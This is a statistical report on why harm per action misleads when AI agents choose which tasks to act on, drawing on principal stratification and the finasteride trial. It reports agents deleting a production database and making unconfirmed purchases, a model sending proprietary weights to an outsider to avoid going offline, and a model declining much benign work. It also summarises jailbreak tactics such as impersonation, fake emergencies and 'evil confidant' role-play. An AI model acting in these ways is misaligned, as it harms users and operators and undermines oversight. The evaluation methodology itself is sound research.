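# Comparing AI policies on harm per action when the policy decides whether to act

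## Three ways to count a policy's harm

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can change a database, send a message or spend money as well as write text. Some of those actions do harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and how OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Evaluators therefore measure how often agents do harm and use the results to compare them, for example a new model with the one it would replace, or one model under two sets of instructions.

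Agents can also decline a task, and some decline far more often than others. An evaluator who divides harms by actions therefore scores each agent on a different set of tasks, which the agent itself chose. Statisticians face the same problem in clinical trials when some patients die before anyone can measure their health.

One of the test agents in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) handles the account desk of an online shop. It looks up customers' profiles and may change only the default shipping address, after it has restated the new address and the requester has confirmed it. Suppose a shop gives such an agent 1,000 requests to change an address. Each request is a *task*. The agent *acts* on a task if it changes the record and declines if it doesn't. A *harm* is a change the customer did not want, such as one that sends parcels to a stranger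 posing as the customer. Real evaluations need finer definitions, but these are enough for the arithmetic.

This report compares *policies*. A policy is a model with its prompt, tools and settings, treated as one way of responding to tasks, because those additions can change whether the model acts. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, reports an "attempted rate", the share of tasks on which an agent went ahead without an explicit refusal in at least one of three runs. The open-source models working on their own attempted every task, and Anthropic's Claude models attempted substantially fewer. Agentic frameworks, which wrap a model in extra software for planning and using tools, mostly had rates near or above 95%, however much safety training the model inside had received. The layout of a question can also matter. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style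 Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that 7.8% of multiple-choice items flipped between an answer and an abstention when only the position of the options changed.

### The three rates

For a policy a, the *acting rate* p_a is the share of tasks on which it acts. *Harm per task*, h_a, is the number of harmful outcomes divided by all the tasks it received, including those it declined. *Harm per action*, r_a, is the share of the tasks it acted on that ended in harm, so that

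r_a = h_a / p_a.

Here are two policies, with invented figures, that have each received the same 1,000 requests:

| | Policy a | Policy b |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks acted on | 800 | 400 |
| Tasks ending in harm | 40 | 30 |
| Acting rate (p) | 80% | 40% |
| Harm per task (h) | 4% | 3% |
| Harm per action (r) | 5% | 7.5% |

Policy b does less harm per task but more harm per action, so a shop that reads only one of these measures might choose differently depending on which one it reads.

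The division works only if every harm in the count comes from an action. As defined here, h_a excludes harm caused by refusals, such as a customer's parcel going astray because the agent refused to update an address. A policy that declines everything therefore scores zero on harm per task, and its harm per action is undefined because it takes no actions.

Rearranged, the formula is h_a = p_a × r_a. A developer can lower harm per task by making the agent act less or by making its actions safer, and h_a alone does not distinguish the two, which is a good reason to measure r_a as well. Rabanser and colleagues similarly split their safety score into the probability that an agent violates a constraint and the average severity of the violations, to separate how often violations occur from how bad they are. The second factor, like r_a, is an average over tasks selected by the agent's own behaviour.

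Which of two real systems looks more harmful can depend on whether harm is counted per task or per action. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) reports how six models answered 570 ambiguous questions about gender from BBQ, a standard test of social bias, in which a model may name a person or choose "unknown". Here, naming a person counts as acting, and naming the person the stereotype points to counts as harm. The model pplx named someone in 8% of the questions, and 81% of those choices fitted the stereotype. The model Kev named someone in 13%, and 59% of those choices did. Multiplying the published shares, which the paper does not do, gives a harm per task of about 6.5% for pplx and 7.7% for Kev, so Kev ranks worse per task even though pplx ranks worse per action. The per-task figures amount to roughly 37 stereotyped answers for pplx and 44 for Kev, a difference too small to settle which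 model is worse on that measure. BBQ's own score for ambiguous questions multiplies how far a model's answers lean toward the stereotype by how often it names someone. The two models' scores are close, at +0.05 for pplx and +0.02 for Kev, which hides the much larger gap between 81% and 59%.

### What each policy would do on each task

To see what r_a and r_b compare, it helps to write down what each policy *would* do on every task, including tasks on which nobody ran it. Statisticians call these *potential outcomes*. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, use the idea for choices between language models: Y(a) stands for the outcome that would follow if a developer set the system to option a. Policies that can decline need two such quantities for each task i:

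- S_i(a) equals 1 if policy a would act on task i, and 0 if it would decline.
- Y_i(a) equals 1 if harm would follow from running policy a on task i, and 0 if not.

Only actions can count as harmful here, so Y_i(a) is 0 whenever S_i(a) is 0. The acting rate p_a is the average of S_i(a) over all tasks, h_a is the average of Y_i(a) over all tasks, and r_a is the average of Y_i(a) over only the tasks where S_i(a) = 1.

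S_i(a) records what a policy would do, which may differ from what it should do. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for agents that users ask to change the state of their environment, measures the gap between the right choice and the agent's by pairing tasks that call for action with tasks that call for abstention. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same policy may act on one run and decline on the next. For such a policy, S_i(a) refers to a single run with its random draws fixed.

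Y_i(a) is zero on a declined task because no harmful change happened, but this does not mean that a change would have been safe had the policy made one. An experiment on people has the same gap. White, Nathan and Faller sent American election officials emails asking how to vote, signed with either a Latino or a non-Latino white name. Officials answered 70.5% of the emails with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those with Latino names. The researchers also compared how friendly the replies were. Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, points out that a reply that was never sent has no tone, and records its tone as "NA". He sorts the officials into four types, who would answer both names, only the Latino name, only the non-Latino white name, or neither.

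### Four kinds of task

Tasks divide in the same way once there are two policies. With the 1,000 address requests, and one possible set of counts:

| | Policy b would act, S_i(b) = 1 | Policy b would decline, S_i(b) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy a would act, S_i(a) = 1** | Both act: 350 | Only a acts: 450 |
| **Policy a would decline, S_i(a) = 0** | Only b acts: 50 | Neither acts: 150 |

These four groups are called *principal strata*, a term from Frangakis and Rubin (2002). Both policies probably act when a logged-in customer confirms a complete new address. If a request has no flat number, a might go ahead while b stops. The reverse can happen if, for example, a's prompt rules out foreign addresses and b's does not. Neither policy should act for someone who has just failed an identity check.

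The top row adds up to a's 800 actions and the left column to b's 400. These totals do not determine the cells, because with the same two acting rates, both policies could act on anywhere from 200 to 400 of the same tasks. Running one policy on a task shows only the task's row or column, since the cell depends on both policies.

Each task stays in the same cell whichever policy the evaluator runs. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, makes this point about patients. The treatment affects whether a patient survives, but it does not affect the pair of facts about whether the patient would survive with the treatment and whether they would survive without it. He also insists that a causal effect must compare the two treatments on a common set of units. For harm done by acting, the only such set is the 350 tasks on which both policies act.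 The difference between the policies' harm rates on those tasks is the *both-act effect*, the counterpart of what trial statisticians call the survivor average causal effect.

### What an evaluator may hold constant

Evaluators often narrow a comparison to make it fairer. Suppose someone grades the 1,000 requests as easy or hard before either policy sees them, then compares the policies on only the hard ones. Neither policy can change a grade given beforehand, so both face the same hard requests and the comparison is fair for those requests. The same is true when evaluators narrow by the language of a request or the age of the account.

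Restricting the comparison to tasks on which the policy acted looks like the same step, but acting is a *post-treatment variable*: something measured after the evaluator has assigned the policy, and affected by it. Written out as probabilities, the two rates are

r_a = Pr(Y_i(a) = 1 | S_i(a) = 1)

r_b = Pr(Y_i(b) = 1 | S_i(b) = 1)

where the bar means "among tasks for which". The conditions after the bars pick out different tasks, 800 in the first line and 400 in the second, with 350 in common. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) carries out this rewriting for randomized experiments in general and concludes that such a comparison has no causal interpretation unless the treatment leaves the conditioning variable unchanged. For agents, that would require a and b to act on exactly the same tasks.

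Assigning tasks fairly doesn't help either. Policies a and b already received the same 1,000 requests, and the sorting happens afterwards, when each policy decides which ones to act on. Frauen and colleagues describe a different problem, in which a router sends harder queries to a larger model and so makes that model look worse in the logs. An evaluator can fix that problem by giving both models the same queries or by assigning queries at random.

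Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain the mechanism with an imaginary trial of a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. The researchers control for pupils' interest in politics, but measure it after the class. Pupils who took the class and still have little interest are mostly those whose interest nothing would have raised. Among pupils who did not take it, the low-interest group also includes many whose interest the class would have raised. Comparing the two low-interest groups may therefore make the class appear to reduce voting even if it did not. The mistake is common among trained researchers. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental studies published in three leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014, and found that 35 had conditioned on something the treatment could have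 affected.

The long-standing warning against adjusting for a post-treatment variable has exceptions. In *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, Rosenbaum (1984) allowed that such adjustment may be advisable in two circumstances in observational studies, where nobody assigns the treatment at random. First, the variable may be a plausible proxy for an important earlier one that nobody recorded, as test scores from the second year of high school may be for scores from before high school. Second, the groups may differ sharply on a variable that the treatment should hardly have affected, which suggests that they differed from the start. Neither exception does much to justify harm per action. The policy itself decides whether to act, so a large effect on that variable is expected, and an evaluator who has the task list can usually measure difficulty directly before the run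 instead of inferring it from the policy's reaction.

Some AI researchers already treat their own figures with this caution. *Off-Target Effects* compares versions of one Korean model on 8,139 ambiguous questions. One version abstained on 92.80% of them and another on 96.98%. The paper reports the share of each version's answers that were stereotyped, excluding abstentions, but only "for completeness", and calls comparing that share between versions "selection-confounded".

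Each harm per action correctly describes one policy on the tasks it chose, but the difference between two of them is harder to interpret. Policy b's 7.5% exceeds policy a's 5% by 2.5 points. This could be because b makes worse changes than a would on the same requests, or because b's 400 requests were riskier than a's 800. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) states that the parallel comparison among surviving patients "compares two populations and need not be a causal effect in either". Likewise, when two policies act on different tasks, the difference in harm per action does not by itself show which would do more harm on the same tasks.

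## How harm per action misleads when policies act on different tasks

Suppose the online shop tests three new policies, B, C and D, on 100 requests to change an address. Eighty are routine, such as a logged-in customer correcting a misspelt street. The other 20 are delicate, such as a request from an unfamiliar device to redirect a parcel that has already left the warehouse. B acts on every request, C acts only on the routine ones, and D acts on the 20 delicate ones and 20 of the routine ones. With invented harm counts, the results are:

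| | Policy B | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks acted on | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| Harms on routine tasks | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Delicate tasks acted on | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Harms on delicate tasks | 10 | none possible | 8 |
| Harm per action | 12% | 5% | 20% |
| Harm per task | 12% | 4% | 8% |

On the 80 routine tasks, where both policies act, B did harm twice and C four times, so C's harm rate of 5% is double B's 2.5%. B's overall harm per action is still more than twice C's, but only because B also acted on the delicate requests, half of which ended in harm.

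Harm per action has the opposite effect on D, making it look much worse than B, at 20% against 12%. But B also acted on all 40 of D's tasks, and it harmed 10 customers on them, a rate of 25%. All 10 harms occurred on the delicate tasks rather than the 20 routine ones. B's overall rate is lower than D's because B also acted on 60 routine requests that D declined, and caused only two harms on those.

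C and D have only 20 routine tasks in common. D did no harm on them and C did harm on zero to four, so D is at least as safe as C on those tasks. Harm per action ranks the policies C, B, D from safest to most harmful. Comparing each pair on the tasks they share shows D to be safer than B and B safer than C.

C may still be the right choice for the shop. It has the lowest harm per task, and its caution is useful if staff can handle the 20 delicate requests by hand. But a manager who picks C because they think it changes addresses more reliably than B has misread the figures.

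A developer could also change harm per action substantially without changing how well the policy carries out any address change. If B declined the delicate requests, its rate would fall from 12% to 2.5%. If it instead declined the 60 routine requests that D declines, its rate would rise to 25%, even though it would cause two fewer harms in total.

### Where the error comes from

A short derivation separates the both-act effect from the rest of the difference. For any two policies a and b, let

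- λ_a be the share of a's actions that fall on both-act tasks,
- m_a be a's harm rate on both-act tasks, and
- o_a be a's harm rate on the tasks that only a acts on.

Policy a's harm per action is the average of its two harm rates, weighted by the share of its actions in each group:

r_a = λ_a m_a + (1 − λ_a) o_a

Replacing λ_a m_a with m_a − (1 − λ_a) m_a and collecting the terms gives

r_a = m_a + (1 − λ_a)(o_a − m_a).

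The same holds for b. Subtracting one line from the other leaves

r_a − r_b = (m_a − m_b) + (1 − λ_a)(o_a − m_a) − (1 − λ_b)(o_b − m_b).

The first bracket is the both-act effect. Each of the other two terms compares a policy with itself, on the tasks that it alone accepts and on the tasks that both accept. Together they are the bias. The invented policies give:

| | Both-act effect | First policy's extra term | Second policy's extra term | Difference in harm per action |
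|---|---|---|---|---|
| B minus C | −2.5 points | 0.2 × (50 − 2.5) = 9.5 | 0 | −2.5 + 9.5 − 0 = 7 |
| D minus B | −5 points | 0 | 0.6 × (3.3 − 25) = −13 | −5 + 0 + 13 = 8 |

In each row, one policy acts on every task that the other accepts, so only one extra term matters. Both terms can matter at once, as in the earlier example of 1,000 requests, where policy a acted on 800 and policy b on 400, with 350 in common. Harm per action was 5% for policy a and 7.5% for policy b. Suppose that 21 of policy a's 40 harms and 14 of policy b's 30 fell on the shared tasks. On those tasks, policy a's harm rate is 6% and policy b's is 4%, so policy a is more harmful by 2 points. Policy a's other 19 harms fall among 450 tasks, a rate of 4.2%, which makes its extra term −1 point. Policy b's other 16 fall among only 50 tasks, a rate of 32%, which makes its extra term 3.5 points. The sum is 2 − 1 − 3.5 = −2.5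 points, the gap that made policy a look safer. If the same harms were split differently, policy a could be safer on the shared tasks as well, and an evaluator who saw only the totals could not tell the two cases apart.

A policy's extra term is zero if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the other policy would act on every task this policy acts on, which makes λ equal to 1. The second is that the policy does harm equally often on the tasks it alone accepts and on the both-act tasks, so the additional tasks don't change its average. The term can't exceed 1 − λ in size, because two harm rates can differ by at most 100 percentage points. If 95% of a policy's actions fall on both-act tasks, its term is at most 5 points, although that may still be large compared with a harm rate of 2%.

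When neither term is zero, the two cancel only if they are equal, and similar acting rates do not ensure this. Suppose two policies each act on 60 of 100 tasks, 40 of them in common, and each does harm on 4 of those 40. The first policy's other 20 tasks produce 8 harms and the second's produce 2. Harm per action is then 20% for the first and 10% for the second, even though they have the same acting rate and are equally harmful on the tasks they share. An evaluator who checks that two models refuse about equally often confirms that their λs are about equal, but does not learn which tasks each model refused.

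Researchers make the same error in clinical trials when they compare the average outcomes of each group's survivors. *A unified framework for bounding causal effects* (2024) calls this comparison a "natural but crude temptation".

### Measuring a selection gap

Research on how language models reason includes a case where the size of such an error is known. Models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are *faithful* if they reflect how the model reached its answer. Some published tests score faithfulness only on problems the model answered correctly, and a correct answer, like an action, results from the model's own behaviour.

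Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, compared scores on correctly answered problems with scores on all problems. They generated arithmetic problems whose steps depend on one another, changed one intermediate value, and checked whether the model's answer to the edited problem was right. Let X be 1 if it was and 0 if not, and let Z be 1 if the model also solved the original problem. The gap between the selected score and the full score is then

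E[X | Z = 1] − E[X] = Cov(X, Z) / Pr(Z = 1),

where E means an average over problems. The average of X among problems with Z = 1 is E[XZ] / E[Z]. Subtracting E[X] and putting both parts over E[Z] gives E[XZ] − E[X]E[Z] on top, which is the definition of the covariance, a measure of how far X and Z rise and fall together. The identity needs no assumption about why they are related.

On 1,000 problems, the model GLM-5.3 solved 515 originals, 507 edited versions, and 299 problems in both forms. Its score on the edited versions is 50.7% over all problems and 58.1% (299/515) over those whose originals it solved. Selecting on the originals therefore raised its score by 7.4 points, with a 95% interval from 4.3 to 10.4. Selecting problems the same way raised the scores of three other models by 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though the intervals for the two smaller increases include zero.

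Comparing problems of equal difficulty may remove only part of such a gap. Pan and Pan grouped GLM-5.3's problems by the number of steps open to editing and found that differences between the groups accounted for 42.8% of the gap. When they grouped the problems by the size of the change in the correct answer instead, the differences accounted for 26.6%. Likewise, grading requests to an agent as routine or delicate in advance removes only the bias that the grades capture.

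Pan and Pan also produced a reversal in simulation. One simulated model scored lower than another over all problems (45.0% against 70.0%) but higher over correctly answered problems (50.4% against 30.8%). The simulation requires models that often reach right answers by a shortcut outside their written reasoning, a behavior the researchers did not detect in the main runs with real models. It therefore shows that a ranking can reverse but doesn't indicate how often this happens with real models.

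The identity in Pan and Pan also gives the extra terms in the formula for two policies, though their paper does not study agents that decline tasks. Among the tasks on which a acts, let X record whether a does harm and Z whether b would act. Then Pr(Z = 1) is λ_a, the gap is m_a − r_a, and a's extra term is that gap with its sign reversed. For B compared with C, the covariance is 0.02 − 0.12 × 0.8 = −0.076. Dividing by 0.8 and reversing the sign gives 9.5 points, as in the table. A policy's harm per action overstates its harm rate on the shared tasks when it does harm more often on the tasks that the other policy would decline.

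Pan and Pan's remedy is harder to apply to agents that can decline requests. A program can work out the right answer to every edited problem, so they advise scoring all of them, including those the model first got wrong. When an agent declines a request, it makes no change to score as harmful or harmless.

### The GAP benchmark

The GAP benchmark for tool-using agents, which Cartagena and Teixeira released in February 2026, shows how much this choice can matter. It tests whether models that refuse harmful requests in words also refrain from carrying them out with tools. Six models act as workplace assistants in six fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In seven scenarios per field, the user seeks forbidden data or actions by impersonating a senior official, inventing an emergency, telling the model to play an "evil confidant", or simply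 asking. Two other scenarios per field are legitimate requests that serve as controls. The simulated tools return whatever the model asks for.

Each scenario has two wordings, and the researchers ran every version three times under each of three system prompts and three monitoring arrangements, for 17,420 usable interactions. An interaction counts as safe if the model attempts no forbidden tool call, whatever it writes to the user. The neutral system prompt tells the model to use the available tools to help, and adds no special advice on safety. Under it, the attack scenarios gave these results:

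| Model | Safe, all interactions | No tool call at all | Safe, given at least one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 74% | 24% |
| Grok | 33% | 21% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 22% | 11% |
| Kimi | 30% | 19% | 14% |
| GLM | 23% | 14% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 7% | 14% |

The researchers collected the data on 14 and 15 February 2026, so the figures describe models of that time and are weak evidence about later ones. The method of comparison matters whichever models are being ranked.

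If we count any tool call as acting and any attempt at a forbidden call as harm, subtracting the first column from 100% gives harm per task, and subtracting the last column from 100% gives harm per action. Claude's harm per task is 20%, compared with 67% to 79% for the other models. Its harm per action is 76%, compared with 85% to 89% for the others. Claude's lead over the model with the next-lowest rate therefore shrinks from 47 points to 9 when harm is measured per action. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage is "primarily one of tool avoidance, not superior policy alignment".

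The first half of that conclusion accurately describes Claude's behaviour, since Claude called no tools in most of its safe interactions. The second half depends on a further assumption, as a calculation from the published rates shows. If Claude had called tools in 93% of interactions, as DeepSeek did, and had attempted forbidden calls in 76% of those, its harm per task would have been about 71%, and most of its 59-point lead over DeepSeek would have disappeared. But the 76% comes from the quarter of interactions in which Claude did call tools. The calculation assumes that Claude would have attempted forbidden calls at the same rate in the other three-quarters. That assumption has little support if Claude made no calls in those interactions because it had recognised an attack.

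Not calling a tool may also have been the right decision. When someone pretending to be a regulator demands patients' records, a model that refuses without opening the database has done what its operator would want. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) treats this decision as a separate safety behaviour, and studies whether models call an available and relevant retrieval tool when the requested operation is harmful. Restricting the GAP results to interactions with at least one call removes every such refusal. In the remaining safe interactions, the model made only permitted calls. If a scenario gives a model little reason to make a permitted call, almost any call will be a violation, whichever model makes it. The narrow range from 11% to 24% may therefore be due partly to the scenarios and partly to similarity between the models.

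Two other results suggest that the models were at least partly selective about when to avoid tool calls. With the neutral prompt, Claude was safe in 98% of the employment interactions but only 49% of the infrastructure ones, so it did not avoid tools in every setting. When the researchers added an instruction to check authorization and to explain a refusal rather than proceed with tool calls, GPT-5.2's safe rate rose from 31% to 73%. Its share of interactions without a call rose from 22% to 67%, while its safe rate given a call rose only from 11% to 15%. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from making no call, as instructed, and the safe rate given a call barely reflects it. Neither result rules out a general reluctance to use tools, since the instruction could have made the model more hesitant to act on legitimate requests too.

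The control scenarios, in which a user asks for permitted data, could show whether a model avoids tools in general or refuses selectively, since only a selective model would use the tools. The paper instead uses them to measure how often ordinary work meets its definition of a forbidden call. Claude made no such calls in 648 control interactions, which would be true whether it called the right tools every time or called no tools at all. DeepSeek's rate was 14.2% over all 648 control interactions and 14.9% over those with a tool call, and the ratio implies that it called a tool in about 95% of the 648. The same calculation is impossible for Claude because its rate is zero. The benchmark's public repository includes the conversation records, so researchers can count Claude's calls on the control tasks directly.

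*Lumen-bench* (2026) shows why that count matters. It pairs 11 harmful requests with 11 benign ones that call for similar tools, such as paying a bribe and paying an authorized invoice. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 benign runs and made no harmful calls in the paired harmful runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 also made no harmful calls, but completed only 61 of its 110 benign runs. A test made up only of harmful requests would give the two models the same score. Haiku made no harmful calls even in the 61 pairs whose benign half it completed, so its zero does not depend on the runs it failed. These results are not evidence of how Sonnet, a different model, treated GAP's legitimate requests.

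Cartagena and Teixeira warn that their overall safe rate measures what models did, not what they would do if tool use were held constant. The rate conditional on tool use doesn't hold it constant either, because each model still decides which interactions enter its average. *AgentAbstain* adds that an agent may learn that it should stop only by using its tools. The conditional rate includes interactions in which an agent looks something up before declining, but excludes those in which it declines at once.

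### Splitting a harmful-action rate in two

Evaluators can separately report runs in which a model neither does harm nor refuses, instead of discarding them. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, do this for one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They give the model a goal that it can keep only by doing harm. In one case, it can avoid ten minutes offline by sending a company's proprietary model weights to an unauthorized outsider. A judge model then classifies each run by whether the model did the harm, refused, or did neither. The last class includes runs in which the model took a harmless alternative or never reached a decision.

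Jaipersaud and Creager call a run *resolved* if it ends in harm or refusal. The harmful-action rate over all runs is then

(resolved runs / all runs) × (harmful runs / resolved runs).

In an office simulation that states all the facts and names the harmful action, the model resolved 76.8% of 1,880 runs, and 59.0% of the resolved runs were harmful, so the overall harm rate is .768 × .590 = .453. The 76.8% is not an acting rate, because it includes explicit refusals (about 31% of all runs) and leaves out harmless actions.

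The split shows how a model arrives at a low rate of harm. In another version of the simulation, where the model has to find the facts by searching a mailbox, only 2.8% of runs ended in harm. Another 84% ended in neither harm nor refusal, which leaves about 13% for refusals. Most of the runs without harm were therefore not refusals, which the harm rate alone would not show. The refusal count is the least certain of the three. One of the researchers checked 30 runs from the simulations by hand and agreed with the judge's labels on 25, but the sample contained only three refusals.

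Comparing the second factor between versions has the same problem as comparing harm per action. When Jaipersaud and Creager presented the conflicts as short written scenarios and asked for a tool call instead of a sentence, the harmful share of resolved runs rose from 52.1% to 84.9%. The resolved share fell only from 91.7% to 86.9%, so a change in which runs were resolved could explain only part of the rise.

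The mailbox comparison is much less secure. The harmful share of resolved runs fell from 59% in the version that states everything to about 18% in the version that requires a search, but the share of runs resolved also fell, from 77% to 16%. The model may have become more restrained, or the conflicts it still resolved may have been ones in which it was already less inclined to do harm. Twenty-five of the 94 conflicts had no resolved mailbox runs, so they did not count toward the harmful share. The multiplication is exact in both versions, but it does not show what the model would have done in the unresolved runs if it had found the facts.

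## What clinical trials do when an outcome exists only for survivors

Doctors who test a treatment for a terminal disease may ask patients to rate their quality of life a year after it begins. Patients who die before then have no quality of life to record, unlike those who only lose the questionnaire. Statisticians call this problem *truncation by death*. *A matching framework for truncation by death problems* (Zehavi and Nevo, 2021) gives examples from other fields. In a study of how job training affects salaries, people who stay unemployed have no salary, and in a comparison of school programmes, pupils who drop out have no final results. An agent's declined tasks fit the same pattern, since the agent made no change that anyone could grade for carefulness.

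Comparing only the patients who are left can make a good treatment look bad. Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 patients to two groups of 100, and treat one group. Each group contains 60 robust patients who would live through the year either way, 30 frail patients who would live only with the treatment, and 10 who would die either way. With invented averages on a scale from 0 to 100, quality of life after a year is:

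| | With treatment | Without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Robust patients (60) | 75 | 70 |
| Frail patients (30) | 40 | dead |
| Patients who die either way (10) | dead | dead |
| Average among survivors | 63.3 | 70 |
| Average with the dead scored as zero | 57 | 42 |

The treatment improves the robust patients' lives by 5 points and saves 30 people. But the treated survivors average 6.7 points less than the untreated survivors, because the frail patients it saved now answer the questionnaire too. A treatment that killed frail patients could raise the survivors' average by removing those patients from it.

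The last row of the table scores the dead as zero, a common approach that Zehavi and Nevo call a composite outcome. Researchers can then average over all 100 patients in each group, and the treatment comes out 15 points ahead. This is a real effect of the treatment, but it combines the robust patients' improvement, which contributes 3 points (60 × 5 / 100), with the frail patients' survival, which contributes 12 (30 × 40 / 100). A doctor cannot tell from the 15 points alone whether the treatment makes life better for people who would have lived anyway.

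### The survivor average causal effect

In 1986, the statistician James Robins proposed answering the doctor's question by estimating the effect among people who would survive whichever treatment they received, according to the history in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (Wang, Zhou and Richardson, 2016). Rubin (1998) and Frangakis and Rubin (1999, 2002) later called this group a principal stratum. Their framework also covers any other event that follows treatment, such as catching an infection or stopping a drug. Researchers can sort people by whether the event would happen to them under each treatment.

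The notation for policies carries over, with being alive after a year in place of acting, 1 for the treatment and 0 for no treatment. Y_i(1) and Y_i(0) are the patient's quality of life in the two cases, and each exists only if the patient would be alive to have it. Wang and colleagues name four types of patient:

| Type | Alive with treatment, S(1) | Alive without treatment, S(0) |
|---|---|---|
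| Always-survivor | 1 | 1 |
| Protected | 1 | 0 |
| Harmed | 0 | 1 |
| Doomed | 0 | 0 |

The survivor average causal effect, or SACE, is the average difference in quality of life among the always-survivors:

SACE = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(1) = S(0) = 1].

Only always-survivors have both values of Y, so the difference is defined only for them. Like a task's stratum, a patient's type does not depend on the treatment received. The SACE is therefore a causal effect, as Ding and Lu (2016) explain in *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores*. In the invented trial, the always-survivors are the 60 robust patients, and the SACE is 75 − 70 = 5 points.

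### What randomization leaves unknown

Random assignment makes each group a fair sample of all the patients in the trial. The survival rate in the treated group therefore estimates what the rate would be if everyone were treated, and the rate in the untreated group estimates what it would be if no one were. But a patient's type depends on both whether they would survive with treatment and whether they would survive without it, and we observe only one of these for each patient. A treated patient who lives could be an always-survivor or a protected patient, and an untreated patient who lives could be an always-survivor or a harmed patient.

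The invented trial shows how much this matters. Its researchers would see that 90 treated patients survived with an average of 63.3, and that 60 untreated patients survived with an average of 70. All three of the following populations would produce exactly those results:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-survivors | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Protected | 30 | 30 | 40 |
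| Harmed | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Doomed | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Always-survivors' average if treated | 75 | 60 | 72 |
| Protected patients' average if treated | 40 | 70 | 52.5 |
| Always-survivors' average if untreated | 70 | 70 | 72 |
| Harmed patients' average if untreated | none | none | 60 |
| SACE | +5 | −10 | 0 |

The treatment helps the always-survivors in the first population, hurts them in the second and has no effect on them in the third. A larger trial would measure the 90%, the 60% and the two averages more precisely, but it would not help the researchers tell which of the three populations they are studying.

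Researchers often assume monotonicity, which means that the treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived. This rules out the third population and fixes the share of always-survivors at 60%, the survival rate without treatment. The first two populations remain, because nobody knows which of the treated survivors the treatment saved. The assumption may also be hard to defend in the trials that need it. Wang and colleagues point out that a trial in an acute disease would typically be unethical if researchers already believed that one treatment improved survival.

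### The finasteride trial

In the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, researchers tested whether finasteride, a drug that blocks the conversion of testosterone into a more potent hormone, could prevent prostate cancer. They randomly assigned 18,882 men aged 55 or over to take finasteride or a placebo for seven years. Doctors recommended a biopsy (a test of small tissue samples) to men whose yearly blood test or physical examination looked suspicious. The researchers also planned a biopsy at the end of the study for every man who had not yet been diagnosed.

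Pathologists grade a prostate tumour by its Gleason score, and the researchers counted a score of 7 or more as high-grade. Only men who get cancer have a tumour to grade, so they correspond to the survivors. Getting cancer corresponds to an agent acting, and having a high-grade tumour corresponds to the agent doing harm.

Thompson, Goodman and colleagues (2003) reported the counts below in *The Influence of Finasteride on the Development of Prostate Cancer*. The numbers of men assigned to each group come from *Finasteride and Male Breast Cancer*. The last row divides the published counts by those numbers, a calculation that is not in the 2003 paper's abstract.

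| | Finasteride | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Men randomized | 9,423 | 9,459 |
| Men in the final analysis | 4,368 | 4,692 |
| Men with prostate cancer | 803 (18.4%) | 1,147 (24.4%) |
| Tumours with a grade | 757 | 1,068 |
| High-grade tumours | 280 | 237 |
| High-grade share of graded tumours | 37.0% | 22.2% |
| High-grade tumours per man analysed | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| High-grade tumours per man randomized | 3.0% | 2.5% |

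Finasteride reduced the number of cancers by about a quarter, but a much larger share of the cancers that occurred were high-grade. Thompson and colleagues concluded that men must weigh the drug's benefits against an increased risk of high-grade cancer. Few doctors later used it for prevention.

The comparison of 37.0% with 22.2% has the same flaw as a comparison of harm per action, because finasteride affects who gets cancer. If the drug prevented only low-grade tumours and left every other tumour unchanged, the 4,368 men on finasteride would have had about 221 high-grade tumours, based on the placebo group's rate. These would make up 29% of the group's 757 graded tumours, up from 22% in the placebo group. On the published counts, selection of this kind could therefore explain nearly half of the gap between 22.2% and 37.0%.

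It could not explain the rest, since the finasteride group had 280 high-grade tumours, not 221. The excess also appears in the rates per man, which do not depend on who gets cancer. Heng and Shaw (2022) calculate in *A Model-Free and Finite-Population-Exact Framework* that a difference this large would arise less than 1% of the time if finasteride had no effect on any man's result. Either the drug caused some high-grade tumours or it changed how often doctors found them.

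The rates per man are also subject to selection, because fewer than half of the men in either group entered the final analysis, and the drug could affect whether a man had a biopsy. Dividing by everyone randomized removes that selection and reduces the ratio between the groups from 1.27 to 1.19, but it counts every man without a result as free of cancer.

### What the later analyses concluded

Finasteride shrinks the prostate, which makes a biopsy more likely to hit a high-grade tumour if there is one. It also makes the blood test and the physical examination more sensitive. Redman, Tangen and colleagues tried to estimate what doctors would have found without these differences in *Finasteride Does Not Increase the Risk of High-grade Prostate Cancer*. They used a later version of the data, with results for 10,182 of the 15,990 men whose seven years were complete.

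Redman and colleagues first adjusted for men who had no result. They estimated each man's probability of having one from characteristics such as age, family history and earlier test results. They then gave more weight to men who had a result despite a low probability, so that these men also represented similar men without one.

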